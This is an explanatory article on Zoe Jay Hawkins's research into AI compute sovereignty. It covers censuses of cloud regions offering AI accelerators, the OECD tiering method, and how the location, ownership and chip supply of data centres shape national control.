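# Zoe Jay Hawkins on compute sovereignty and national AI infrastructure

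## Who is Zoe Jay Hawkins, and what is compute sovereignty?

Zoe Jay Hawkins is an Australian technology policy researcher and a co-founder of the Tech Policy Design Institute, a think tank in Canberra. With Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the Oxford Internet Institute, she has mapped where the world's computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) is located and which countries' companies own it. They study compute sovereignty, a state's control over the AI computing resources it relies on. The term is ambiguous because control can depend on where the machines are, the nationality of the company that owns them, or the nationality of the chip supplier.

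### Career and funding

Hawkins began as an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank. She then worked for the Australian government on communications, innovation and foreign policy, both in the public service and as a ministerial adviser. According to her Oxford Internet Institute profile, she oversaw the development of the Online Safety Act 2021 while advising the communications minister. She left government for Amazon's international public policy team, where she managed digital policy for Australia and New Zealand. She studied for a master's at the Oxford Internet Institute from September 2022 to September 2023 and, according to Young Australians in International Affairs, wrote her thesis on the foreign affairs relationship between big technology companies and governments. She returned to the institute as a research associate from November 2024 to October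 2025.

After her degree, she also led policy design at the Australian National University's Tech Policy Design Centre. The university cut the centre's funding in late 2024 during a budget crisis, as Startup Daily reported in *Atlassian and government back tech policy think tank after ANU cans it* (2025). In January 2025, the former diplomat Johanna Weaver, the entrepreneur Sunita Kumar and Hawkins relaunched it as the independent Tech Policy Design Institute, where Hawkins is now deputy executive director.

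The institute's government and industry backers have a stake in what it studies. Its early backers included two federal departments (finance, and industry, science and resources) along with Apple, Atlassian, Adobe, Salesforce, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon run two of the largest clouds covered in Hawkins's research, and she used to work for Amazon. Weaver, the chief executive, told Startup Daily that having many kinds of funder prevents capture by any one of them. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about reliance on a single funder, but a weaker one where several funders want the same thing, such as more data centres in Australia.

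### The joint research

The research with Lehdonvirta and Wu grew out of an Oxford project that ran from April 2023 to March 2024 with money from a German foundation, the Dieter Schwarz Stiftung. Shortly before it began, Lehdonvirta (2023), in *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, had argued that the computing power behind large AI models can be out of reach even for medium-sized states. Four joint publications followed:

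- Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2023), in *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world*, examined why other countries host American or Chinese cloud data centres; a journal version appeared in 2025.
- Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, published in 2024, took the first census of where AI chips are available for rent.
- Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, extended the census to nine cloud providers and split the term into the three levels of location, owner and chip supplier.
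- Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, turned the counting method into a 2025 working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, with Hawkins as third of five authors.

Hawkins is lead author only of *AI Compute Sovereignty*. Her institute has since moved on to "AI agency", a wider measure of a country's power to shape its AI future. The main report on AI agency, *Expanding AI sovereignty to AI agency*, is by Hodgman, Lehdonvirta and Page and does not list her as an author.

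### What a developer rents

Suppose that in 2023 a start-up in Melbourne wanted to build a language model for hospitals. It would have needed AI compute, the specialised computing resources used to train and run AI models. The scarce resource is the accelerator, a chip suited to AI work, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. A large model requires hundreds or thousands of accelerators, wired together in a data centre that draws megawatts of power.

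Few start-ups can buy that, so the company looks for someone else's machines to use. Lehdonvirta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of large provider. Governments fund scientific supercomputers, mainly for academic and military users. Most of these were not designed for AI training, though LUMI in Finland, with 11,912 GPUs, is large enough to serve AI developers. Companies such as Meta own private clusters, which they use themselves or rent to another firm. The third kind is the public cloud, which is computing that a company rents on demand to any customer. "Public" here means open to the public, as in "public house", and doesn't imply state ownership.

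The very large cloud providers are called hyperscalers. The main American ones are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which together control nearly two-thirds of global cloud infrastructure services, according to Duffy's *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*. Their Chinese counterparts are Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. In practice the three kinds of provider overlap. A firm can open a private cluster to paying customers once its own demand falls, and many government "national compute" projects run on hyperscalers' equipment.

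The start-up opens an account with Amazon and must choose a cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres that the provider names after a nearby place. Its choice is limited because many regions lack the best chips. The Oxford Internet Institute's project page, *The political geography of AI infrastructure*, gives the example of Amazon's P4d, a GPU server that the company then offered in only seven regions: Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Seoul, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Dublin. A Melbourne customer that wanted to use one had to send its data overseas.

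That was mostly tolerable for training, which builds the model. Nobody is waiting for an answer while a model trains, and experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues said that developers could usually send such work to the United States without a significant loss of performance. Distance matters more for inference, which runs the finished model, because each time a nurse types a question, the request has to travel to the data centre and back, and a longer trip adds delay. Older chips could often cope with inference, so the start-up might sensibly have trained its model in Oregon and run it from Sydney. This division has since become less clear because, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 gained their abilities partly by using far more compute for inference.

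The start-up's work has now run in two countries, on machines that the same American company owns. Which government controls its compute depends on whether one thinks the machines' location or their ownership matters more.

### From data to chips

Sovereignty ordinarily means a government's supreme authority within a territory. Hawkins and colleagues trace the digital version to the internet debates of the 1990s, long before governments cared about accelerators. Autocratic governments have used the term to argue that states should run the internet, rather than have companies, engineers and civil society share the job. More recently, Western democracies have used it to mean strategic autonomy, or freedom to act without interference from a foreign government.

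Data sovereignty was the narrower concern about who can access stored information. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance heightened this concern, as did the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American law enforcement demand data from US companies wherever it is stored. The newsletter *Sovereign Compute* treats June 2025 as the turning point in that dispute, when Microsoft France testified under oath to a French Senate hearing that it could not guarantee to keep data stored in France from the US authorities.

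Compute became part of the sovereignty debate as AI made computing power scarce. A 2023 OECD guide to national compute planning focused on capacity, effectiveness and resilience, and listed sovereignty as one part of resilience, along with security and sustainability. By 2025 sovereignty had become a goal in its own right. Hawkins and colleagues write that almost every western democracy has adopted policies since 2022 to increase its autonomy over computing resources, including subsidies and other measures to bring parts of the supply chain home.

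Companies that sell AI infrastructure also use the language of sovereignty. Tarre (2026), in *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*, describes a five-part national strategy that Nvidia recommends to governments, including "locally owned AI factories". A country that followed this advice would own its data centres but could still buy every accelerator from Nvidia, so this version of sovereignty leaves out the dependence that Nvidia profits from. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues more generally that companies selling sovereignty as a product risk defining it on their own terms.

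Governments do not agree on the meaning either. The newsletter *Sorting for Sovereignty* observes that India subsidises tens of thousands of GPUs and backs selected start-ups to build domestic models, while the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building enormous data centres that run largely American chips and models. India's policy emphasises domestic models and languages, and the Gulf states focus on hosting the hardware. In Europe the emphasis is legal, and one proposed test of a sovereign cloud is "immunity from non-EU law", which in practice means a European headquarters and European storage. *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026), a critique of such rules from the International Center for Law & Economics, doubts that these requirements can provide that immunity. It cites *King v. OVH*, in which a Canadian order reached a cloud provider even though its headquarters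 and the data were in the EU.

None of these is the single correct definition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that states may seek sovereignty in some layers of the technology while depending on others for the rest, and that a country behind the frontier may reasonably put fast adoption first. Hawkins herself takes a similar view. In the Carnegie India podcast *Scarcity, Sovereignty, Strategy*, she and Ranjan discussed why it is misleading to treat sovereignty as something a country either has or lacks (Ranjan and Hawkins, 2025).

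### Why territory might give a state power over AI

Research on compute governance offers one reason for a government to care where chips are. Its fullest statement is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them across a border in seconds, but chips are physical objects, so officials can count them, measure their capacity and deny someone the use of them. Officials can also find a large cluster, because it fills a building and uses a great deal of electricity. A handful of companies dominate key steps in chipmaking, so governments only have to watch a few places.

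Lehdonvirta and colleagues add that location matters because a state has territorial jurisdiction over any data centre within its borders. This is the easiest form of legal authority to enforce, and small states have it as well as large ones. A law aimed at a data centre abroad is much harder to apply, and the other state may contest it. The government hosting a data centre is therefore in the best position to set conditions on its use. It could, for instance, require an audit of the algorithm and the training data before a developer starts a training run. A host with only chips suited to inference can still decide which finished models may run on them, but it has less say over how developers build those models.

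The argument matters most for countries with no other way to influence AI. The United States has jurisdiction over most leading developers, and the European Union can set terms for access to a market those developers want. A data centre may be the best source of influence for a country with neither advantage.

It is less certain how much power this confers, and most of it is still potential. Sastry and colleagues say that some compute policies are at the pilot stage while others still need fundamental research, and they warn of risks to privacy and of concentrated power. Developers may evade controls, and better algorithms or small specialised models may make dangerous results possible with little compute. If training work can move abroad at little cost, as the Oxford interviews suggest, a host country that sets demanding conditions alone may lose customers. Sastry and colleagues also count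 the concentration of chip-making among the attractions of compute governance, but this helps the states that are home to the key suppliers and does little for a state that only hosts the finished chips.

### Other reasons to want compute at home

Rule-making is only one reason governments care where compute is located. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* also cites low latency (a short delay between request and answer), investment and secure access. These reasons don't all call for the same policy, since some require only that the machines be nearby and others depend on who owns them.

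Latency is the simplest case because it depends on where a server is, whoever owns it. A signal takes as long to reach an American-owned server in Sydney as an Australian-owned one there, and a data centre in a neighbouring country may be close enough.

The benefits of investment also depend mostly on where the building is. The host country gets construction jobs and local contracts whoever owns the building, though a foreign owner can take the profits home. Hawkins and colleagues list energy, water and land use among the burdens, and the host country bears these in full even when it has no say in the company.

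Ownership starts to matter when the goal is to keep data out of a foreign government's reach. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that cloud companies must obey the laws of their home country as well as those of the places where they operate, and that some home-country laws, such as the US CLOUD Act and China's National Intelligence Law, may apply abroad. An American warrant can therefore still reach data in a local data centre if its owner is American. Domestic ownership prevents this, although the OVH case suggests that foreign governments can still obtain data in other ways.

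Secure supply is the hardest to sort, because the right protection depends on what the government fears. If the fear is a severed undersea cable, or a neighbour that reserves its data centres for its own firms, machines located in the country are a good protection, whoever owns them. If the fear is that a foreign government will order its companies to withdraw service, the country needs a domestic owner. Neither domestic location nor domestic ownership helps if the supplier's government stops the sale of new chips or restricts the models themselves. Spatial Source noted in June 2026, in *Geospatial features strongly in Australian AI report*, that the US government had banned foreign use of Anthropic's best models. An Australian company with its own data centre and accelerators would have been no better placed to use them.

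## Where is the world's AI compute, and how was it counted?

A government needs to know what compute it already hosts before it can decide what kind of compute sovereignty it wants. Cloud companies treat the number and location of their accelerators as highly confidential, but they have to show customers which chips are for rent in each cloud region. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins therefore used that information.

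### How the census works

Lehdonvirta and colleagues listed each provider's cloud regions from its website and customer interface, and used a database of the world's cities to find roughly where each region was. For each region, they recorded whether a customer could rent each type of chip. They then counted the regions in each country. In Japan, for example, they counted nine, four of which offered some kind of GPU.

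The first census covered six providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) as of October 2023. The researchers looked for five types of Nvidia GPU. The H100, launched that year, was the most powerful for training common AI models. The A100 dated from 2020 and the V100 from 2017. Nvidia had made the H800 and A800 for China to get around US export restrictions, which the US government later extended to cover both chips. The researchers found no H800s or A800s for rent anywhere.

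They left out custom accelerators such as Google's TPUs for logistical reasons. This is a serious gap because they think TPUs probably make up a significant fraction of all AI compute.

The team also interviewed ten experts to check the method and help explain the results. Five were researchers, three worked for hyperscalers and two worked in policy. The team found them through its own professional networks, so the interviews are more useful for providing informed explanations than for testing them.

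### The map in October 2023

The six providers had 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 in 30 countries offered at least one of the GPUs. China and the United States together had almost as many GPU regions as the rest of the world. China had more GPU regions, but the United States had better chips.

| | Regions with any GPU | With H100 | With A100 | With V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
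| China | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| All other countries | 52 | 1 | 21 | 45 |
| World | 101 | 9 | 48 | 81 |

The only region outside the United States that offered the H100 was in the Netherlands. No Chinese region offered it, but TIME pointed out in its report on the findings that this means only that cloud companies did not list any H100s there. Smugglers were already bringing restricted chips into China.

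Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

- **Compute North** is the 17 countries with at least one region offering an A100 or H100, which makes them relevant to training. Besides the United States and China there are 15, and the authors place all of them except India in the Global North.
- **Compute South** is the 13 countries with nothing newer than the V100, which suits inference better than training. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Switzerland.
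- **Compute Desert** is everywhere else, including nine countries that had cloud regions but no GPUs in them.

The labels are coarser than they sound and work better as an analogy than as a ranking. Ten of the 17 countries in the Compute North, including Australia, each qualified because of a single region with A100s. Taiwan, whose company TSMC dominates advanced chip manufacturing, was in the Compute South because its one GPU region had only V100s. Finland was in the Compute Desert despite having the LUMI supercomputer, because the census covered only commercial clouds. Lehdonvirta told TIME that the terms were just an analogy to draw attention to global divisions.

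### Why the best chips were in so few places

American export controls are the obvious explanation for China's weaker chips. Chinese cloud companies imported some A100s before the controls took effect, but the H100 was off limits from its launch. The much weaker V100 was still legal to sell, and two-thirds of China's GPU regions had nothing more powerful. One interviewee thought any smuggled chips would go to private clusters, because a public cloud provider that openly broke the rules could lose its ability to buy permitted chips from Nvidia.

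Export controls do not explain why Switzerland or Mexico also had only old chips. New chips may take time to spread. Nvidia is an American company with its strongest distribution networks at home, so American data centres may get new models first. If so, the gap should narrow as supply catches up.

Economies of scale would prolong the gap. According to one interviewee, very few cloud customers do groundbreaking AI development, so a provider does better to build a few very large clusters than to spread out its capacity. Companies training large models first concentrated in the United States, and the providers put their training chips there. Developers elsewhere could use those clusters remotely, so growing demand in other countries did not necessarily lead to new clusters nearby. The World Bank describes compute as highly tradable across borders and estimates that the United States accounts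 for 87% of global cloud computing exports, which fits this account.

Remote training is difficult for some developers, however. In a 2025 New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, Satariano and Mozur describe Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages on rented computers outside Africa. Its staff fit their work into the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster. The Oxford interviewees who said that distance caused developers little trouble may have been thinking of places with better connections.

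Latency and the cost of moving data, by contrast, are reasons to run inference near the user. The interviewees thought this was why V100s had spread further than A100s, and the census did find V100s in more countries (27, compared with 17 for A100s). But the V100 came out in 2017 and the A100 in 2020, and three extra years to spread would produce the same pattern. The census alone can't separate the two explanations.

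Israel, Italy and Sweden complicate the diffusion story. Lehdonvirta and colleagues write that only the United States had more regions with A100s than with V100s, but their country table shows that these three did too, each with one A100 region and no V100 regions. Providers may equip new regions with whatever chip is current, in which case a region's construction date matters more than its distance from California.

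Local demand probably matters too. Japan, Britain and France had as many A100 regions as V100 regions, and all three have substantial AI industries. One interviewee said that some European organisations needed to train large models on data that could not leave Europe, and expected the hyperscalers to respond. Electricity is another constraint, though the Oxford paper does not discuss it as a cause. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Satariano and Mozur that the company chooses sites largely by market need, power and skilled labour, and that many places in Africa lack reliable electricity.

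### The 2025 census

Hawkins and colleagues published a larger census in June 2025, using data from the end of 2024. They added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, to the original six, and the nine companies represent about 70% of the global market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers counted 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI accelerators. The United States had 26 of those 132, China 22 and the European Union 27. In South America only Brazil had any, and in Africa only South Africa.

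Accounts of the paper differ on how many countries host the 132 regions. The New York Times article gives 32, while Deloitte, quoting the paper as posted in June 2025, gives 34. The best-supported figure is 33. ITPro gives a breakdown that adds up to 33, with 24 countries that have chips for training and nine that have chips only for inference. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* also gives 33 and 24. Deloitte has the same 24, so its total is higher by one country with chips only for inference.

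Between the October 2023 census and the one at the end of 2024, the count of countries hosting AI compute went from 30 to 33, and the count of those able to train AI models went from 17 to 24. The researchers changed what they were counting between the two censuses, so these increases don't by themselves show that AI compute is spreading.

The extra providers affect the comparison between the two censuses least, because European companies ran only six of the 132 regions in the second. The original six companies ran the other 126, up from 101 in the first. The change in the list of chips affects the comparison more. The first census covered five Nvidia models, while the second included accelerators from other suppliers, some of them Chinese. The European Union's total rose from 11 regions to 27, far more than the new providers can explain. Some of that increase is probably new hardware, and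 some may be chips that were already there but not on the first list.

In 2023 Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had one cloud region with GPUs, but a year later only Brazil was listed. It seems more likely that the researchers stopped counting the chips in the other three countries than that cloud companies removed them during a boom. None of the four countries had anything newer than the V100, which was seven years old by the end of 2024. China's total also fell, from 27 regions to 22, and 18 of its regions in the first census had only V100s. A stricter standard for which old chips count would explain both declines, but this is an inference. Some of the change may be real, since providers can retire old servers without replacing them.

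Intelligent CIO LATAM reports that Google is bringing its TPUs to a Latin American cloud region for the first time, with its sixth-generation model, Trillium, going to São Paulo. The 2023 census left out TPUs, so this investment would not have added to Brazil's score.

### The OECD version

In October 2025 Lehdonvirta and colleagues published the method as an OECD working paper so that the organisation could track compute regularly. The OECD says it started with the public cloud because small companies, universities and public agencies can all use it, and because information about it is easier to get than information about private or government clusters. The method is also cheap and transparent, because anyone can check a provider's listings.

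The results published with the paper come from the 2023 census, which the OECD treats as a pilot. Of the 38 OECD members, 13 hosted compute suitable for training, four hosted compute suitable only for inference, and 21 hosted neither. The OECD's summary reports 101 cloud regions in member countries, with or without GPUs. This figure is easy to confuse with the number of regions with GPUs worldwide, which also happens to be 101.

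The OECD has since automated the work for OECD.AI, its AI policy website. Software now queries each provider's public interface for a list of what it offers. The OECD now counts by a smaller unit, the availability zone, which is a subdivision of a cloud region and may contain one or more data centres. It sorts chips into four tiers and assigns each zone the tier of its best chip.

| Tier | Suitable for | Examples |
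|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia A100, H100 and B300; Google TPU v6e |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia V100, A10 and L4 |
| 3 | Inference | Nvidia T4; AWS Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia P100 and M60 |

Fine-tuning means adapting a finished model with some further training. By including it, the OECD classifies the V100 more accurately than the simple split between training and inference did. It also adds the custom chips that had been left out. But the top tier is so broad that a zone with A100s from 2020 ranks the same as one with the far newer B300. Placing a chip also takes some judgement, and the published list puts Google's TPU v3 in two tiers.

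These figures do not continue the Oxford series. They count zones instead of regions, so a provider that divides one region into three zones now adds three to a country's total instead of one. They also cover different companies, since the OECD has added Baidu but does not yet cover Huawei, which was in both Oxford censuses. The website also reports each tier as a share of a country's own zones, so a country whose only zone has A100s would score 100% for the top tier, while a country with A100s in 30 of its 60 zones would score 50%.

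This matters more now that the numbers have an official use. The working paper was intended to supply data for the OECD.AI Index, a composite measure of national AI capabilities that the OECD (2026) launched in February. The OECD warns against treating the compute results as a definitive measure of success, because countries' needs differ and some may do better to secure access to machines abroad.

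### What a count of regions leaves out

All of these counts record whether a chip is available, not how many there are. Suppose one country has a single region with 10,000 H100s, and its neighbour has three regions with 100 each. The neighbour has the higher count, three regions to one, but only 300 chips. Both countries belong to the Compute North, but a developer who needs 2,000 chips for a training run can find them only in the first.

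The Oxford team knew this and asked its interviewees for quantities, but none could or would give them. They said the number of GPUs varied widely between regions, and that some regions had so few that only a few customers could use them. They generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. China might have made up for weaker chips by installing more V100s. Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that adding quantities would probably strengthen the main patterns.

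Data on electrical capacity also suggest that counting regions makes compute look more evenly spread than it is. The World Bank estimates that in June 2025 high-income countries had 77% of the world's capacity, measured in megawatts, at co-location data centres, which rent space to other companies for their servers. Upper-middle-income countries, including China, had 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%. In the 2023 census, high-income countries had 58% of GPU regions, upper-middle-income countries 39% and lower-middle-income countries 3%, all of it in India. The comparison is rough, since the World Bank's figures are for a later date and cover ordinary computing as well as AI.

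Other writers have nevertheless used the counts as measures of capacity. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites the first census as evidence that a few countries host most advanced AI compute capacity. The census lists places where chips are for rent, so it cannot establish this claim, which may well be true. Deloitte goes further and predicts that companies outside the United States and China will double their 10% share of "global capacity" by 2030. The 10% comes from the New York Times article, where it is a share of data centres.

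The census also leaves out all compute that doesn't belong to the public cloud providers it covers. The NZ Herald article describes two such sites, OpenAI's data centre project in Texas, which has an estimated cost of US$60 billion and its own natural gas plant, and a converted room at the National University of Córdoba that holds some of Argentina's most advanced AI hardware. The census also excludes the 340,000 A100s and H100s that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was buying for its own use in 2024.

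Omitting smaller commercial providers is a particular problem in poorer regions, where the largest cloud companies have built least. Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, planned to open a data centre in South Africa in 2025 with hundreds of Nvidia chips, the first of five in Africa. It expected the project to meet only 10% to 20% of African demand. Even so, the project could be the continent's most important new source of compute for a start-up in Nairobi, and a census of the nine large providers would not include it. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that local firms outside their sample may contribute meaningfully to their home markets.

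The researchers told TIME that the first census was the closest public estimate of where the most advanced AI chips were, and a good proxy for the rest. The census is good evidence of whether a company can rent a training chip from a major cloud in its own country. It has probably become a weaker proxy for total compute, because the biggest AI companies now build so much for themselves. Better figures would have to come from the owners of the compute. Norway already requires data centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues expect more governments to introduce disclosure rules.

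## Who controls the compute that a country hosts?

A count of cloud regions includes every AI data centre located in a country, so an Amazon region in Sydney counts as Australian compute. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three levels of compute sovereignty: where the data centres are, the nationality of their owner, and the nationality of the chip supplier. A country can do well at one level and badly at the next, and which level matters most depends on its government's goals.

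### Owners and chip suppliers

At the end of 2024, American companies operated 87 of the world's 132 AI cloud regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to the New York Times article in the NZ Herald. Sixty-three of the American regions and 19 of the Chinese ones were outside the operator's home country. Combined with the counts by territory, these figures imply that American companies ran about three-quarters of the 84 AI regions outside the United States and China.

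At this second level, Hawkins and colleagues consider a country most sovereign when its data centres are on its territory and domestically owned. ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. The European claim is weak because European companies ran only six regions in total, which means foreign companies must have run at least 21 of the European Union's 27. A European country can apparently qualify with one domestically run region while its businesses rent most of their AI compute from Amazon or Microsoft.

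The choice of providers also partly determined the result. The researchers picked companies from the United States, China and Europe because these regions account for 78% of world spending on cloud infrastructure. No country elsewhere could have qualified, however many data centres its own companies ran.

Countries differ in whose clouds they host. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, looked at all the cloud data centres of the six American and Chinese hyperscalers in October 2023, including those without accelerators. Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan hosted only American ones, Malaysia and Thailand hosted only Chinese ones, and others hosted both. By 2025, however, both American and Chinese companies were building in Malaysia.

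At the third level, almost every country depends on the United States. Voronoi puts American chipmakers' share of the world's AI accelerators at over 95%, though that figure is probably a share of cloud regions, since the census does not count chips. Only the United States and China have domestic suppliers, so the European countries that qualified at the second level fail at the third. Chinese clouds abroad mostly depend on American chips too. Of the 19 Chinese-run regions outside China, 16 used Nvidia chips bought before US restrictions took effect.

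A government that controls chip exports can stop future shipments, but the accelerators already in a data centre keep running. The home government of the data centre's owner, by contrast, can give orders about machines already in use. American governments have used chip exports as a bargaining tool. The Biden administration let a company in the United Arab Emirates have AI technology from Nvidia and Microsoft in return for the company's agreement to exclude Chinese suppliers. Kenya's president attended a state dinner in Washington in 2024, and several months later the United States left Kenya off the list of countries with open access to advanced chips.

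The third level stops at the company that sells the chip, but the supply chain goes further back. Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture its best chips, and TSMC relies on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The newsletter *Sovereign Compute* concludes that no country, including the United States, controls every layer.

### Australia at each level

Australia passes at the first level, but only modestly. The 2023 census found one region with A100s there, while the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, lists Australia with Italy and South Korea among US allies that have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Both can be true because that one region may be small.

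Australia does not qualify as sovereign at the second level. This result was certain because none of the nine companies in the census is Australian, and it understates what the country has. The Queensland University of Technology article *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* names Macquarie Government, Vault Cloud and AUCyber as Australian examples of sovereign data and compute. However, Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Australia appears to be following Britain in storing classified material on the cloud of Amazon, an American company.

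Australia has no domestic accelerator supplier, so like nearly every other country it lacks sovereignty at the third level. *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, published by the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, argues that Australia "conflates the presence of data centres on its soil with sovereignty". In the framework's terms, this means mistaking the first level, where the data centres are located, for the other two.

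### How a foreign government can reach a local data centre

A state that wants evidence from abroad would ordinarily ask the other state for help. An extraterritorial law instead requires the company to provide the evidence, wherever its buildings are. Suppose American investigators want files that an Australian firm keeps on an Amazon server in Sydney. Under the CLOUD Act, they can serve an order on Amazon in the United States, and Amazon must hand over data it controls even though the server is in Australia. Its staff can retrieve the files remotely.

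Lehdonvirta and colleagues also cite Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which serves American intelligence agencies rather than the police. China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. The researchers write that this law "is thought to have comparable effects", a more cautious claim than they make about the American laws.

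These laws give governments access to data, but a government would need another power, such as sanctions, to switch off a foreign customer's compute. Lehdonvirta and colleagues think both governments could deny cloud services to sanctioned organisations. They describe a brief accidental outage at one Amazon data centre in Virginia that froze banking apps, warehouses and home security cameras across the eastern United States. A complete and lasting loss of cloud access would be far worse, though they consider it very unlikely.

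The history of undersea cables helps explain why ownership has become so important. Groups of national telecoms companies built the early fibre-optic cables, and nearly all came ashore at a few places, such as Miami and Porthcurno in Cornwall. The American and British governments could tap them because the landing points were on their territory. Since 2010 hyperscalers have increasingly built their own cables between data centres around the world. The network is now more spread out, but a few companies own much more of it, and their home governments can gain access to it through those companies.

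American companies run an estimated 48% of data centre projects outside the United States, weighted by investment value. The estimate comes from a dataset of 775 projects and uses investment as a proxy for compute capacity. In the 2025 census, American companies ran 63 of the 106 AI regions outside the United States, or 59%. Weighting by investment takes some account of size, which the census could not. But investment is only a rough guide to the number of accelerators, because it also covers land, buildings and power, whose costs vary between countries.

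The 48% measures how much compute could be subject to American law through its operators, not how often American authorities have used that power or whether a given operator could in practice read its customers' data. The other 52% isn't free of foreign influence either, since some of it may belong to companies from other foreign countries or run on American chips.

### Why countries host American or Chinese clouds

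If ownership carries these risks, governments might care whose data centres they host. Lehdonvirta and colleagues tested this using the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's theory of weaponised interdependence. In their theory, economic networks form around a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can use it to spy on other countries or cut them off. The original theory explained hubs mostly by economic forces such as economies of scale, and did not explain why a country would choose one power's hubs over another's.

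The article compares three explanations:

- **Economic forces.** Cloud companies follow demand, so a country that imports more from the United States than from China should host more American data centres.
- **Great-power rivalry.** Washington and Beijing push their own clouds into other countries and press them to reject the rival's. China, for example, sponsored an Alibaba data centre in Manila while its ships were clashing with Filipino vessels.
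- **Choices by the host government.** Governments steer towards the clouds of their security partners and away from those of their adversaries. After Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine moved its critical government registries to American clouds.

The researchers counted 316 availability zones in 37 countries and territories outside the United States and mainland China, of which 219 were American and 97 Chinese. They then used logistic regression, a method for estimating how several factors change the odds of an outcome. Here the outcome is that a zone belongs to an American company, and *p* is its probability:

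ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ imports + β₂ exports + β₃ cooperation + β₄ conflict

A positive β means that the factor is associated with more American cloud. The table gives odds ratios from the researchers' preferred model for a one-standard-deviation shift towards the United States on each measure.

| Factor | Measure | Odds that a zone is American |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | Imports from the US relative to those from China | × 1.46 |
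| Exports | Exports to the US relative to those to China | No clear effect |
| Security cooperation | NATO or other formal US ally, against membership of or observer status in the China-backed Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | × 1.35 |
| Conflict | Opposite sides in a militarised dispute since 1990, with the US or with China | × 0.67 |

Trade and security together explained more of the variation than either did alone. Security therefore seems to affect cloud investment beyond its usual effect on trade. Taiwan, for example, imports far more from China than from the United States but hosts only American cloud providers.

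Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that economic forces and host governments' choices explain the pattern better than great-power rivalry does, because they found that conflict with China is associated with less Chinese cloud infrastructure. It should be associated with more if the powers were using data centres to extend their hold over countries they were already threatening. A government with two sets of hubs on offer can at least refuse one of them.

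This reading is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. A cloud company may avoid a country that is hostile to its home government, or that government may forbid it to invest there, and either would produce the same negative result. The statistics are also fragile. A provider may open several zones in a country at once, so the 316 zones are not 316 separate decisions. When the researchers let each country have its own baseline, the effects kept their direction and similar sizes, but none remained statistically significant. They attribute this to the small sample, and prefer the simpler model partly because the data did not meet the assumptions of the more complex one. The data also cover cloud computing in general at one point in time, so they cannot show whether governments have grown more careful since AI made accelerators scarce.

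### When the owner is not the operator

The second level of the framework treats an owner's nationality as a sign of control, but a data centre's owner may not control its daily operations. For example, an American company might own a data centre in Canberra, while Australian staff run it, hold the encryption keys and can disconnect it from the company's network. An Australian company might own a second data centre there and run it on American cloud software, which the supplier updates remotely. The framework would rank the second as more sovereign. Yet an American warrant might yield less from the first, because its owner cannot read the data, and a withdrawal of software support could damage both.

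Cloud companies now sell products designed to give customers this kind of control. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), reviewed products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that these companies offer more domestic control over computing infrastructure, data and the local use of models, but concluded that buyers "will remain structurally dependent on them for the long-term" (quoted in CIO Dive). The products can also be expensive and hard to operate. Whyman (2025), in *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum*, argues more broadly that sovereign controls raise costs, slow growth and reduce innovation.

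ITPro reports that Microsoft and Google have tried to reassure foreign customers by promising to store their data locally. This addresses concerns about where the data is, but as American companies they remain subject to the CLOUD Act. Local control of the encryption keys would protect the data better, provided the companies have no other way to access it.

A domestic company can also buy the hardware, as Deutsche Telekom is doing with Nvidia for a "sovereign" AI cloud. Like the "AI factories" that Nvidia recommends to governments, this still leaves the country dependent on an American supplier. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the American security think tank CNAS, points out that a national data centre built to escape American clouds shifts the dependence to another layer of American technology.

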